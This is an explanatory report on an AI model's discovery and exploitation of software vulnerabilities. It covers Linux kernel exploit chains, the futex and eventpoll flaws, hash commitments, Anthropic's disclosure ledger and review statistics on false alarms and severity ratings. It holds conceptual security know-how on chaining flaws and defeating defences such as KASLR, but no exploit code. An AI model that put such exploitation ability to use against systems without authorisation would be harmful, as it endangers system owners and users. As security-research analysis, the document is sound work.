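The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. It divides the processor and memory among programs, and programs must go through it to open a file or send data over a network. This lets the kernel enforce rules about who may do what. On a shared server, for example, it stops one customer's programs from reading another customer's files. Only the administrator's account, called root, can override these rules.

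The kernel must prevent ordinary users from changing its memory, where it records who has which permissions. Someone who could alter those records could become root, which is called local privilege escalation. An attacker does not necessarily need an account on the machine to attempt this. Many attackers first break into a web application, which normally runs with few permissions, and then use a kernel flaw to take over the rest of the server.

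A single kernel flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read or change some of the kernel's memory. Linux has several layers of defence that make one such ability hard to use. One of them, KASLR, puts the kernel's code and data at random places in memory, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know where to make the change. If a second flaw reveals the locations, the first becomes much more dangerous.

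Combining flaws in this way is called chaining. Each flaw supplies part of what the attacker needs, so a flaw that looks minor by itself may be serious when combined with others. Fixing any one flaw stops that attack, but attackers can still use the others in a new chain until developers fix them too.

### Success from inside, failure from outside

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had "nearly a dozen examples" of the model chaining two, three and sometimes four vulnerabilities into a working Linux exploit. The model found the vulnerabilities itself, and the exploits gave root access. The researchers said all the exploits in their post worked with every defence switched on.

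Carlini and colleagues gave no total for the Linux flaws, and the number of chains is not enough to work it out. Eleven chains with no flaws in common would need at least 22 flaws, but several chains could share one, especially one that defeats a common defence such as KASLR. Carlini and colleagues also published no cost for the Linux search, though they did for OpenBSD and FFmpeg.

Claude Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an attacker write outside the proper area of kernel memory. Many of these were reachable over a network, but the model failed to exploit any of those. It had scanned the Linux code several thousand times, compared with about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues attributed the failure to the kernel's layered defences but did not specify which ones had stopped the model.

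Remote attacks on a kernel are usually harder than local ones, because a local attacker can run programs on the machine and see how the kernel responds to many different requests, while a remote attacker can often do little more than send network traffic. Even so, the model had succeeded remotely against FreeBSD, where the faulty function had no stack canary and, as Carlini and colleagues noted, the kernel's location is not randomised. The contrast with Linux suggests that such defences still help against a capable model, although the two systems had different flaws, so this is not a controlled comparison.

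This part of Anthropic's account is fairly credible because the company had no obvious reason to invent a failure. The remote flaws may still be dangerous, since a flaw that doesn't let an attacker control a machine can sometimes crash it. The result is also not a lasting limit on AI models. By October, Anthropic was offering newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals.

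Carlini and colleagues expected protections to weaken if they work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can get through tedious work quickly. They expected "hard barriers" such as KASLR to remain useful. One of the Linux chains they mentioned did get past KASLR, but the model needed an additional flaw to do so and could not have succeeded through persistence alone.

### The two Linux flaws on the dashboard

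In the launch post, Carlini and colleagues identified one Linux fix by its commit number, e2f78c7ec165, which refers to a single recorded change to the code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-31554* (2026), the official record written by the Linux kernel project, lists the same commit among the fixes for that flaw, as does the US government's copy, NIST's *CVE-2026-31554 Detail* (2026). The fix named at launch therefore corrects the first Linux flaw on the dashboard.

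The second flaw on Anthropic's dashboard is CVE-2026-43074, which the kernel project recorded in *CVE-2026-43074* (MITRE, 2026). Like the first, it is a use-after-free error, in which the kernel keeps using memory after releasing it.

| | CVE-2026-31554 | CVE-2026-43074 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Futex code, which lets programs wait for one another | Eventpoll code, which lets a program watch many files or connections at once |
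| Possible effect | Local privilege escalation | Local privilege escalation |
| Severity | High (7.8 out of 10) | High (7.8 out of 10) |
| Affected from | Linux 6.7 | Linux 6.4 |
| Fixed in | 6.12.80, 6.18.21, 6.19.11 and 7.0 | 6.6.136, 6.12.83, 6.18.24, 6.19.14 and 7.0 |
| Private report, by Anthropic's dates | 23 March 2026 | 29 March 2026 |
| Patch release | 2 April, by kernel records | 11 April, by Anthropic's dates |
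| CVE record published | 24 April | 6 May |
| Credit in kernel records | Reported by Nicholas Carlini, fixed by Peter Zijlstra | Fixed by Nicholas Carlini |

The severity ratings are weaker confirmation than they appear. The kernel project says in the record for CVE-2026-43074 that its guidance treats a use-after-free as high-impact. The rating is therefore based partly on the type of error and does not mean that the project had tested Anthropic's exploit. The project also seems to have added the scores late, because NIST's copy of the record for CVE-2026-31554, last modified on 24 April, has no score.

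Both flaws are more recent than those in OpenBSD and FreeBSD. *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux*, Anthropic's ledger entry for the futex flaw, traces it to a change in May 2025, but the kernel project lists every version since 6.7 as affected because the fix corrects code written in 2023. The project's wider range is the safer guide for administrators.

### How the kernel developers responded

In his report on the futex flaw, which Anthropic published in August, Carlini was frank about how little he understood of the exploit. He wrote that he had validated the flaw himself but had checked the exploit only by running it, which gave him root on a pre-release version of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux. Running an exploit is a sound test of whether it works, even if the tester cannot explain every step. He also attached a patch written by a language model and warned, "I'm way out of my depth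 on this patch here."

The kernel developers did not use that patch. Three days after the report, Peter Zijlstra (2026) wrote a different, eight-line patch in a change headed *tip: locking/urgent*, and credited Carlini as the reporter. Zijlstra's explanation begins "Nicholas reported that his LLM found it was possible". Zijlstra neither praised the model nor complained about it, and didn't name Anthropic or Mythos Preview.

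Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Linux 6.19.11*, announced the release containing the fix on 2 April, which matches Carlini and colleagues' statement on 7 April that developers had patched the flaw "last week". The fix was one of many in a release that changed 350 files, and its one-line description didn't identify it as a security fix. The release also included a patch by Carlini for an error in another component, io_uring, that let a program read memory outside the proper area. Kroah-Hartman doesn't say how Carlini found that error, and Anthropic's dashboard has no CVE record for it.

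Carlini reported the eventpoll flaw and supplied the fix. Carlini (2026) explained in *PATCH AUTOSEL 6.18 eventpoll* that the kernel could release memory while another thread was still using it. The kernel developer Christian Brauner signed off on the patch. On 20 April another developer, Sasha Levin, proposed adding it to the older 6.18 series. Levin's message has a section headed "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus", which contained only an error message. Kernel developers were evidently already using language models in their work, with some caution.

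Carlini believed that a July 2025 change meant to fix a different problem in the same code had introduced the eventpoll flaw. The kernel project again gives a wider range of affected versions, starting with 6.4.

Linux users usually get kernel fixes through a distributor such as Red Hat. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43074 kernel* (2026), the company delivered the eventpoll fix to two of its extended-support releases on 13 and 14 July, about three months after the patch date in Anthropic's ledger. On 4 August, Akiyoshi Kurita wrote on the same page that someone had published a working exploit. Anthropic did not release its own report until 17 August, so withholding the details did not prevent an exploit from appearing first.

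### Whether these flaws belong to the launch chains

Carlini and colleagues cited the futex fix as an example after writing that most of "these exploits" were unpatched or only recently patched. Their preceding paragraph was about chains of two to four flaws, but Carlini's private report describes an attack that relied on the futex flaw alone. The researchers may have meant "these exploits" to cover all their local attacks on Linux, or the model may have also used the flaw in a chain. Neither the launch post nor the ledger shows which explanation is correct.

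The eventpoll flaw fits the description of the chains better. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux*, Carlini reported on 29 March that an exploit combining this flaw with two others gave root access to a user with no special permissions. The date and the number of flaws match the launch claim, but no source identifies this exploit as one of the nearly one dozen chains. The entry credits the discovery to "Claude" without specifying the model, and the ledger covers findings by several models.

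These two cases make the broader claim more plausible because they confirm that Carlini was reporting serious Linux flaws to the kernel developers in the weeks before the launch, and that the developers accepted and fixed them. The cases can't establish the number of chains, however. Anthropic published four hash commitments for Linux exploits at launch but has not revealed the contents behind them.

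### Two statements about patching

Anthropic's two main launch documents gave different impressions of how safe Linux users were on 7 April. On the Project Glasswing page, Anthropic listed the OpenBSD flaw, the FFmpeg flaw and a chain of "several vulnerabilities" in the Linux kernel as examples of the model's work, and said they "have all now been patched". Carlini and colleagues wrote on the same day that most of the Linux exploits were unpatched or only recently patched.

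Both statements can be true, because the Glasswing page described one chain and Carlini and colleagues wrote about all of them. A reader who saw only the Glasswing page could still have concluded that the Linux problem was fixed, even though several chains probably still worked.

It is also hard to tell which chain Anthropic meant. Kernel developers released a fix for the futex flaw on 2 April, before the launch on 7 April, but the published attack on that flaw used no others. The published attack on the eventpoll flaw used three flaws, but Anthropic's ledger lists that patch under 11 April, four days after the launch. That date may be slightly wrong, since the ledger also lists the futex patch under 11 April. Still, the eventpoll fix did not reach the 6.19 series until version 6.19.14, three releases after the futex fix.

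Anthropic may have meant a third chain that it has not published, or it may have used "patched" loosely, to mean that developers had fixed enough of the flaws to stop the attack. Carlini wrote in the eventpoll report that developers had already patched one of the three flaws, but that a different flaw could take its place. For a user, a chain is fully repaired only when developers have fixed every flaw in it.

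### The detailed Linux exploits used known flaws

Carlini and colleagues described two Linux exploits at length in the launch post. Both targeted old flaws that had already been patched, not zero-days. The researchers thought that publishing the details of such flaws added little risk.

Those two exploits also came from a different test than the search for new flaws. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory-safety flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that it considered potentially exploitable. The researchers then asked it to write a privilege escalation exploit for each, using additional flaws if necessary, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. No person helped after the initial prompt.

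The model chose 40 of the 100 flaws on the original list as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, which is more than 20 of the original 100. This measures only how well the model writes exploits. The two exploits in the post are not typical of the rest, because the researchers selected them as the best demonstrations of the model's abilities.

The conditions were also easier because both published exploits required a special permission that most well-secured machines do not give to ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues said they were also reporting several zero-day exploits of similar complexity that did not need this permission. The eventpoll report, published four months later, supports this claim.

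The researchers acknowledged that the model might have used information about the old flaws from its training data. They thought this did not explain its exploits, because it had written equally sophisticated ones for new flaws. This argument is reasonable, but in April readers had to take it on trust because almost all the Linux exploits offered for comparison were secret.

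## Findings announced without details, and what has since been revealed

On 7 April, Anthropic withheld details of many findings besides the Linux exploits. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hash commitments for some of the withheld findings. Several flaws that resemble the withheld ones have since become public, but Anthropic's disclosure dashboard does not link them to the April hashes.

### The unnamed findings

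Carlini and colleagues reported the following effects for each type of software:

- Web browsers: the model found and exploited flaws in every major browser. One exploit let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the visitor's bank. Another let a malicious web page change the memory of the operating system's kernel.
- A virtual machine monitor: a customer on a shared cloud server could write to memory outside their own virtual machine. This made it easy to crash the host program, but the model could not turn the flaw into a takeover.
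- Cryptography libraries: some flaws let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, or decrypt private communications.
- Web applications: outsiders could make themselves administrators, log in without a password or second factor, or delete data.
- Smartphones: flaws in the built-in software gave full control of the phone, and another flaw bypassed the lock screen.
- Closed-source operating systems: some flaws let an attacker crash servers over a network, and others let an ordinary user take over a desktop computer.

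Human researchers contributed more to the browser results than to most of the others. For several browsers, the model found the flaws and built a first exploit by itself. The researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity", which produced the two attacks in the list. Those attacks are therefore stronger evidence of what experts could do with the model than of what it could do alone.

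The virtual machine monitor had a memory flaw even though its developers had used a memory-safe language, the remedy CISA recommends for memory errors. Such languages let programmers switch off the protection where a program must work directly with the hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. The cryptography flaws were mistakes in particular programs, and Carlini and colleagues did not report any weakness in the underlying mathematics.

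Because the researchers had no source code for closed-source products, the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program. It then looked for flaws in the reconstruction and checked them against the original program.

### How a hash commitment works

Suppose Anna wants to prove that she chose a secret word before a game began. She numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adds up the letters of her word, TEA, and announces the total, 26 (20 + 5 + 1). After the game she reveals the word, and her friends repeat the sum to check it. Because many words add up to 26, her friends could not have worked out the word from the total, but Anna could also cheat by claiming her word had been EAT.

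Real hash functions make this kind of cheating impractical. Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3-224, which turns a file of any length into a string of 56 letters and digits. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding two that do would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts by the best general method. An outsider who wants to work backwards from a hash to an unknown file can only guess the contents and test each guess, which is easy for a three-letter word but impractical for a long technical report.

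A matching hash shows that the file existed by the day the hash appeared and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true. An unsupported claim or a mistaken bug report can be hashed just as well as an accurate one. Someone still has to read the report and reproduce the flaw to confirm that it is real.

A hash also doesn't show that a flaw was new. In June, the security company VulnCheck pointed to several findings that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. It compared them to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic may still have found some of these flaws before they were patched and reported them late. A hash that outsiders had seen before the patch could have shown whether Anthropic's discovery came first.

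Finally, a hash does not show how serious a flaw is, so readers cannot use it to tell a report on a trivial crash from one on a flaw that endangers every online bank.

### The 15 commitments in the launch post

The 15 hashes cover seven written reports and eight proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Three of the reports each seem to be paired with a proof of concept for the same attack, so the number of separate findings is probably closer to 12, which is very small compared with the thousands of flaws claimed.

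The commitments also omit some of the most striking claims. None covers a web application. Two cover browser exploits, which is too few to prove that the model had exploited every major browser. For closed-source systems, the commitments cover a lock-screen bypass and a remote crash, but not the attacks that gave full control of smartphones or desktop computers. Even if Anthropic revealed the contents of all 15 commitments, outsiders would have to take those claims on trust or wait for other evidence.

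Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document behind it within "90 plus 45 days" of reporting the flaw to the affected party. Ninety days is a common deadline for a fix, and the other 45 presumably give users time to install it. Flaws reported by 7 April therefore had a deadline of 20 August 2026 at the latest, and any reported after the launch would have a later one. Some deadlines may have been earlier, since the launch post does not give the date of each report.

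On the Project Glasswing page, Anthropic made a slightly different promise, to reveal the specifics "after a fix is in place". If a vendor never fixes a flaw, only the first promise would require publication. VulnCheck also noted that Anthropic reserves the right to change its deadlines.

On 17 July 2026, five weeks before the August date, the launch post still showed all 15 hashes.

| Category | Hashes still shown on 17 July | Reason given in April for secrecy | Similar flaws now public |
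|---|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit chains | 2 of 2 | No exploit patched | See the browser makers' own reports |
| Virtual machine monitor | 1 of 1 | Unpatched | Firecracker |
| Local privilege escalation, FreeBSD | 2 of 2 | Disclosure still under way | The two local flaws patched on 21 April |
| Local privilege escalation, Linux | 4 of 4 | Mostly unpatched or only just patched | The futex and eventpoll flaws |
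| Smartphone lock-screen bypass | 1 of 1 | Unpatched | None on the dashboard |
| Remote crash of an operating system | 1 of 1 | Unpatched | None on the dashboard that clearly matches |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 of 3 | Two not yet public, the third to follow under the disclosure policy | Botan, wolfSSL and others |
| Linux kernel logic flaw | 1 of 1 | Unpatched | None on the dashboard that clearly matches |

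It is unclear whether Anthropic had revealed the details behind any of the original 15 hashes by 20 August. Its dashboard, updated on 2 November, lists a different set of hashes and does not mention those 15. On 19 November, Anthropic's Project Glasswing page still carried the April promise, with no note on whether the company had kept it.

The last column of the table lists only resemblances. A reader can't check the April hashes unless Anthropic releases the exact files it hashed. Published reports about the flaws, such as those Anthropic released over the summer for FreeBSD and Linux, aren't enough.

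### The later ledger

Anthropic's disclosure ledger first appeared on 22 May and had 7,349 entries by November, far more than the launch post. Each ledger hash covers a structured summary of one finding, including the project, the type of error, the severity ratings and the steps for reproducing it. Anthropic computes these hashes with SHA-3-512, a longer version of the function it used in April. Because both the function and the hashed document differ, the same flaw would have unrelated hashes in the launch post and the ledger, so nobody can match the two lists by comparing hashes.

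An entry starts with only a hash and a date. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, Anthropic adds the status and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic adds the project's name and usually the report. A reader can then download the summary and check its hash.

Anthropic also promises never to delete a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. Otherwise, a dishonest company could commit to many doubtful reports, reveal the ones that proved correct, and quietly delete the rest.

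Anthropic says a withdrawn entry may be a false alarm, a known issue, or a finding whose summary somebody edited, since any edit produces a new hash and a new entry. An entry withdrawn before Anthropic reveals the finding shows only a hash and a date, so outsiders cannot tell how many withdrawn entries were mistakes. This weakens a criticism in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which counted 245 withdrawn entries and two duplicates against 202 fixed ones and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claimed accuracy.

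In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, found only 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. The main ledger had 82 CVE numbers, while the separate list of CVE records had 70. Some of the CVE gap may exist because Anthropic lists a record only after the responsible authority has published it, but that rule does not explain the difference between the two counts of fixed flaws. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to produce the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

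He also objected that Anthropic updated the ledger in large batches, so a finding's stated reveal date may not be the day outsiders could first read it. The hashes can prove that a summary has not changed, but not that the accompanying dates or totals are reliable.

### Botan

Botan is a library that programs use to encrypt connections and check certificates. A certificate is a digital document that links a website's name to its encryption key. A program trusts it if a recognised authority has vouched for it. If the program accepts a forged certificate, an attacker who can intercept the connection can pose as the real website and read everything the user sends.

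Because of the flaw CVE-2026-34580, Botan did not properly check that a certificate was identical to one it already trusted, so it could accept a forged certificate for any website. OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, lists version 3.11.0 as affected and 3.11.1 as the fix. The security company Wiz found no workaround other than updating.

The Botan flaw was new, unlike the famous ones in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and affected only one release. NVD's *CVE-2026-34580 Detail*, the US government's record, explains that the function at fault had a misleading name. The function became dangerous in version 3.11.0, when the developers extended other code that relied on what the name implied. The FFmpeg flaw had a similar history, but its dangerous code survived for 16 years.

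According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, Carlini reported the flaw on 27 March, the maintainer replied the same day, and a fix followed on 6 April. Carlini said at the start that a language model had found the bug, but that he had validated it himself and vouched for the report. Wiz describes the advisory as crediting him "with Claude (Anthropic)". Neither that credit nor the ledger entry specifies Mythos Preview.

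As with the FreeBSD flaw, the commitment date proves little. Anthropic dates the commitment to 28 March, but the summary it hashed dates from 14 May, more than five weeks after the fix. The credit in the advisory is much better evidence, because Botan's maintainers knew who had reported the flaw.

### wolfSSL

wolfSSL is another cryptography library, common in routers, industrial equipment and other small devices. Its most serious flaw on the dashboard is CVE-2026-5194, which Anthropic lists as critical. The flaw concerned certificates signed with ECDSA, a widely used method of digital signature, and let an attacker forge one for any website. As with Botan, an attacker would also need a way to get between the victim and the real website.

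These devices often go years without an update, and some never get one. A fix in the library protects them only after the manufacturer includes it in new software and the owner installs it.

Anthropic's search found many other problems in wolfSSL. The dashboard has 13 CVE records for it: one critical, five high, five medium and two low. Five of the 13 are failures to check that a certificate or data is authentic. These are mostly logic flaws, which are harder to validate automatically than memory errors.

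One of the three undisclosed cryptography reports may concern a flaw in Botan or wolfSSL. Carlini and colleagues wrote on 7 April that one report concerned "a critical vulnerability" in certificate checking that had become public that morning. The Botan flaw fits the timing because Anthropic dates its fix to 6 April, and the ledger's patch date for the two local FreeBSD flaws is also a day before their public advisories. But the model rated the Botan flaw as high severity, whereas the dashboard lists the wolfSSL flaw as critical. The other two reports may concern flaws that the dashboard lists in OpenSSL and other well-known cryptography libraries.

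Whichever flaw it was, Anthropic had less reason to keep this report secret than any of the others, because the flaw was already public at the launch. Yet its hash was still in the post more than three months later.

### Firecracker

On the afternoon of 7 April, the day of Anthropic's launch, Amazon Web Services disclosed a flaw in Firecracker, its open-source virtual machine monitor. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), someone with full control of a virtual machine could make Firecracker write outside its intended memory bounds. This might crash the Firecracker process or, in some circumstances, let the attacker run code on the host computer.

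The attacker had to be root inside the virtual machine, and the operator had to have enabled a way of connecting virtual devices that is off by default. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a customised kernel in the virtual machine. The flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, and Amazon fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Operators who could not update could return to the default setting, with some loss of speed.

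Amazon rated the flaw's severity as high, at 8.7 out of 10, in NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). It said that no AWS service was affected, so the danger was to other organisations running Firecracker with the optional setting. AWS thanked Anthropic for the report but did not name a researcher or a model.

The Firecracker flaw closely resembles the one in the unnamed virtual machine monitor. Firecracker is written in Rust, a memory-safe language. In both cases a customer could write to the host program's memory, and a crash was much easier to achieve than a takeover. Carlini and colleagues expected to be able to discuss the flaw they had found "soon", and Amazon published its notice the same day.

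Firecracker may well be the program Anthropic meant, but other virtual machine monitors also use Rust, and memory errors in the code that handles virtual devices are not unusual. Amazon did not mention Anthropic's launch post in its notice, and Anthropic does not link the Firecracker flaw to the April hash. Anthropic could settle the question by releasing the file behind the hash.

### Web applications

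Although Anthropic made no commitments for web applications, some of the flaws now on its dashboard match the kinds it described in April. Two are in Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program. Anthropic lists CVE-2026-29198 as a critical flaw that let someone bypass the login completely and gain administrator permissions. It lists CVE-2026-48929 as a high-severity flaw that let someone without an account delete files.

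These cases make the April description more believable, since flaws with the same effects turned up in real products and received CVE numbers. But they can't show that Mythos Preview had already found these flaws in April, because the dashboard covers several Claude models and includes findings from after the launch, and there is no hash from 7 April to compare the flaws with.

### Could outsiders check the claims?

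At the launch, outsiders could not check most of what Anthropic claimed, as Schneier and Lie pointed out in Schneier on Security. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of detail made some of their claims "difficult to verify", but said that publishing details of unpatched flaws would have been irresponsible because it would have put users at risk.

Few security researchers would dispute this reason for withholding the details, but some critics objected to announcing the flaws before they were patched. flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?* compared Anthropic with established research teams such as Google's Project Zero, which report a flaw privately, give the vendor 90 days and publish a full account after the patch. Such teams, the blog said, "don't hold press conferences before patches ship". On this view, Anthropic could have kept the flaws secret and also waited to announce them.

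Anthropic wanted to warn the industry, and it could hardly have given dozens of organisations access to the model quietly, especially after the leak in March. These reasons justify announcing the model and the programme without waiting, but they are weaker reasons for publishing a vulnerability count in the thousands that nobody outside the company could check.

Without releasing the secret reports, Anthropic could have asked an independent group to examine a random sample and publish only the results. The contractors' review before the launch was similar, but Anthropic paid for it and published only the results on severity. Affected vendors could also have confirmed receiving serious reports without giving details. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind, but did not propose one to check its own claims.

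The objection is now weaker for open-source software, because anyone can read patches, advisories and many of Anthropic's original reports. It remains strong for phones and closed-source operating systems. Anthropic's dashboard covers only open-source projects, so unless the company publishes the documents behind the remaining hashes, only the vendors can confirm those findings.

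## How many of the reported flaws are real and serious

Reviewers have confirmed that more than 90% of the candidates they checked are real flaws, but that a much smaller share are serious. By May 2026, they had found that 62% of the checked candidates the model rated high or critical were real and deserved a high or critical rating. Maintainers have often rated the flaws as less severe than the model did. Outside firms have not reviewed most of the candidates, so any estimate of the total depends on how well the checked ones represent the rest.

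### The 198 reports behind "thousands"

Carlini and colleagues based their launch estimate of thousands of serious flaws mainly on the model's own severity ratings. Contractors who checked 198 reports gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The estimate depends on the model's ratings being equally accurate for the reports nobody had reviewed.

If the researchers had drawn the 198 reports at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably be between 84% and 93%. But they sent the most severe findings to the contractors first, and a copy of the model had already filtered out reports it classified as false or trivial. They did not publish how many of the 198 had each rating or which projects they came from.

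It is unclear which way this selection pushed the result. Contractors may agree more easily about an obviously dangerous bug, which would make the model look better. But a critical rating can be too high but not too low, and outside firms later lowered the model's critical ratings far more often than its high ones.

Agreement on severity is also weak evidence of how many reports were false alarms. If a contractor finds that a reported bug doesn't exist, there is no severity to agree on, and Carlini and colleagues did not explain how they counted such reports. In their Globe and Mail essay, Schneier and Lie pointed to tests of similar models, in which AI that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code.

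### What reviewers had found by May

On 22 May, Anthropic published the first figures on false alarms. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as both real and high or critical, which gives the following breakdown:

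| Result of the check | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real flaw | 165 | 9.4% |
| Real, but of medium or low severity | 493 | 28.1% |
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Fewer than one in ten of the reviewed reports was a false alarm, but the severity ratings were less reliable. The model had rated all 1,587 real flaws high or critical, while reviewers rated only 69% of them that way. Exact agreement on severity was therefore at most 69%, below the 89% reported at launch for a much smaller group. Anthropic did not mention the earlier figure in its May update.

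Reviewers had checked 28% of the candidates that the model rated most severe but only about 1% of the others, so these 1,752 candidates were not a random sample of its output either. Anthropic's dashboard that day showed 1,900 reviews across all severities, so only about 150 could have been of the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low. Of the 1,900 reviews, 90.8% had confirmed a real flaw.

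According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the software supply chain company Echo thought the 1,900 reviewed reports were unlikely to be a random sample, so the 90.8% might only show how good the best candidates were. Anthropic's descriptions confirm that it prioritized severe findings, but not whether it also sent reviewers the most convincing reports first, which would be a more serious bias.

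### The projection of nearly 3,900

Based on the May review, Anthropic projected that the model would prove to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code, even if it found nothing more. That figure is the 6,202 top-rated candidates multiplied by the review's 62.4% pass rate, or about 3,870.

Of those, reviewers had already confirmed 1,094. The other 2,780 or so are an estimate for the 4,450 top-rated candidates that nobody had checked, and the total changes considerably if those turn out worse than the first batch:

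| Share of the 4,450 that are real and serious | Projected total |
|---|---|
| 62.4%, as in the first batch | About 3,870 |
| 31.2%, half as many | About 2,480 |
| 10% | About 1,540 |
| None | 1,094 |

The total stays above 2,000 if about one in five or more of the unchecked candidates are real and serious. "Thousands" is therefore a fairly safe description, at least of the findings up to late May, but the figure of 3,900 is much less certain.

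The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out every candidate the model rated medium or low, and some of those would turn out to be serious. Another reason it could be too high is that it counts findings rather than distinct flaws, and Anthropic later marked many ledger entries as duplicates of each other.

The launch claim of "over a thousand" additional critical flaws has less support. By November, the severity comparison on Anthropic's dashboard included only 189 findings that outside firms had rated critical and 1,222 they had rated high. The unreviewed candidates may include more critical flaws, and the launch claim also covered closed-source software, which the dashboard omits.

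### The November rate

Anthropic says that by 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The total had grown to 37,966, leaving about 83% without an outside review. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews, so the model was adding candidates much faster than people could check them.

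The rise from 90.8% to 94.2% doesn't show that Mythos Preview became more accurate, because the May figure covered only that model, while the November figure also covers other Claude models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that 5,008 candidates had been reviewed and 4,576 confirmed by 26 August. Between then and November, reviews rose by 1,368 but confirmed flaws rose by 1,433, so Anthropic also seems to have changed how it counted some older reviews.

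New reviews alone can't produce that result, because the rate would have reached only 93.2% even if all 1,368 had confirmed a real flaw. Anthropic may have reclassified some older findings or removed some false alarms from the total. In its dashboard notes, Anthropic explains why three other totals fell in November but doesn't explain this change. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questioned the higher rate and asked how it accounted for duplicates and withdrawn findings.

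The 94.2% rate applies only to candidates sent to the firms. Unscreened reports can be wrong much more often. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 such reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic defines the true positive rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, "including duplicates and 'won't fix' findings". A finding therefore counts even if somebody else had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The maintainer might leave a bug alone because, for example, ordinary users can't reach the faulty code or the bug falls outside the project's threat model, the set of attacks that the software is meant to resist. If a program crashes when it reads a damaged settings file that only the administrator can edit, the bug is real, but the maintainer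 may reasonably see no security problem.

Anthropic uses this definition because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. Only the maintainer can say whether the project will fix the bug, and may not do so for months. The definition is reasonable for measuring whether the model reports bugs that do not exist, but weak for measuring how many useful findings maintainers receive. Anthropic warns that the number is only one proxy for impact and that a firm may have misjudged some findings.

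### How the outside firms rated severity

Anthropic's November dashboard compares the model's first severity rating with the outside firm's rating for 1,868 findings in the ledger:

| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
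| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

The model's and the firms' ratings were identical in 88.0% of cases and within one level in 97.9%. The second figure is weak evidence that the model rates findings well, because the firms rated only 55 of them low, and labelling every finding "high" would have been within one level 97.1% of the time. But that approach would have matched the firms exactly in only 65% of cases, so the 88% does show that the model's ratings contain useful information.

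The critical ratings were the least reliable. The firms agreed with 170 of 302, or 56%, compared with 96% of the high ratings. They judged 14 of the 302 to be low severity. These errors matter because a maintainer may drop other work to deal with a critical report. Across all levels, the model rated 169 findings too high and 56 too low by the firms' standards.

Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the model's own ratings. The security company Tenable tested Mythos Preview as part of Project Glasswing and reported in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that repeated runs differed by as much as 30% in the number of findings and their severity rankings. The model's first rating therefore depends partly on chance, and averaging several runs might give a better one.

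### Why the ledger makes agreement look higher

In the November comparison, the firms confirmed that 1,373 of the 1,430 findings the model had rated high or critical (96%) belonged in one of those two levels. In the May review, the equivalent share of real flaws was 69%.

Better ratings can't be the whole explanation. By May, reviewers had lowered 493 of the model's high or critical ratings to medium or low, but the November table contains only 57 such cases. Unless the firms later revised hundreds of their ratings, at least 436 of the earlier disagreements are missing from the November table.

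The likely reason is that the table covers only findings in the ledger, which lists those Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company gives priority to high and critical ones. When a firm lowers a rating to medium, Anthropic has less reason to report the flaw soon, so the disagreement may never reach the table. Suppose the model rates 100 real flaws as high and a firm lowers 30 of them. If Anthropic lists the 70 whose rating the firm confirmed and only three of the others, the model and the firm agree in 70 of the 73 listed cases, or 96%.

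Anthropic has documented that it prioritizes severe flaws and that the table covers only some of the reviewed findings. It has not published a rule for leaving out findings that a firm has downgraded. The ledger also contains hundreds of medium-severity findings, so a lower severity rating doesn't automatically exclude a finding.

### How maintainers rated severity

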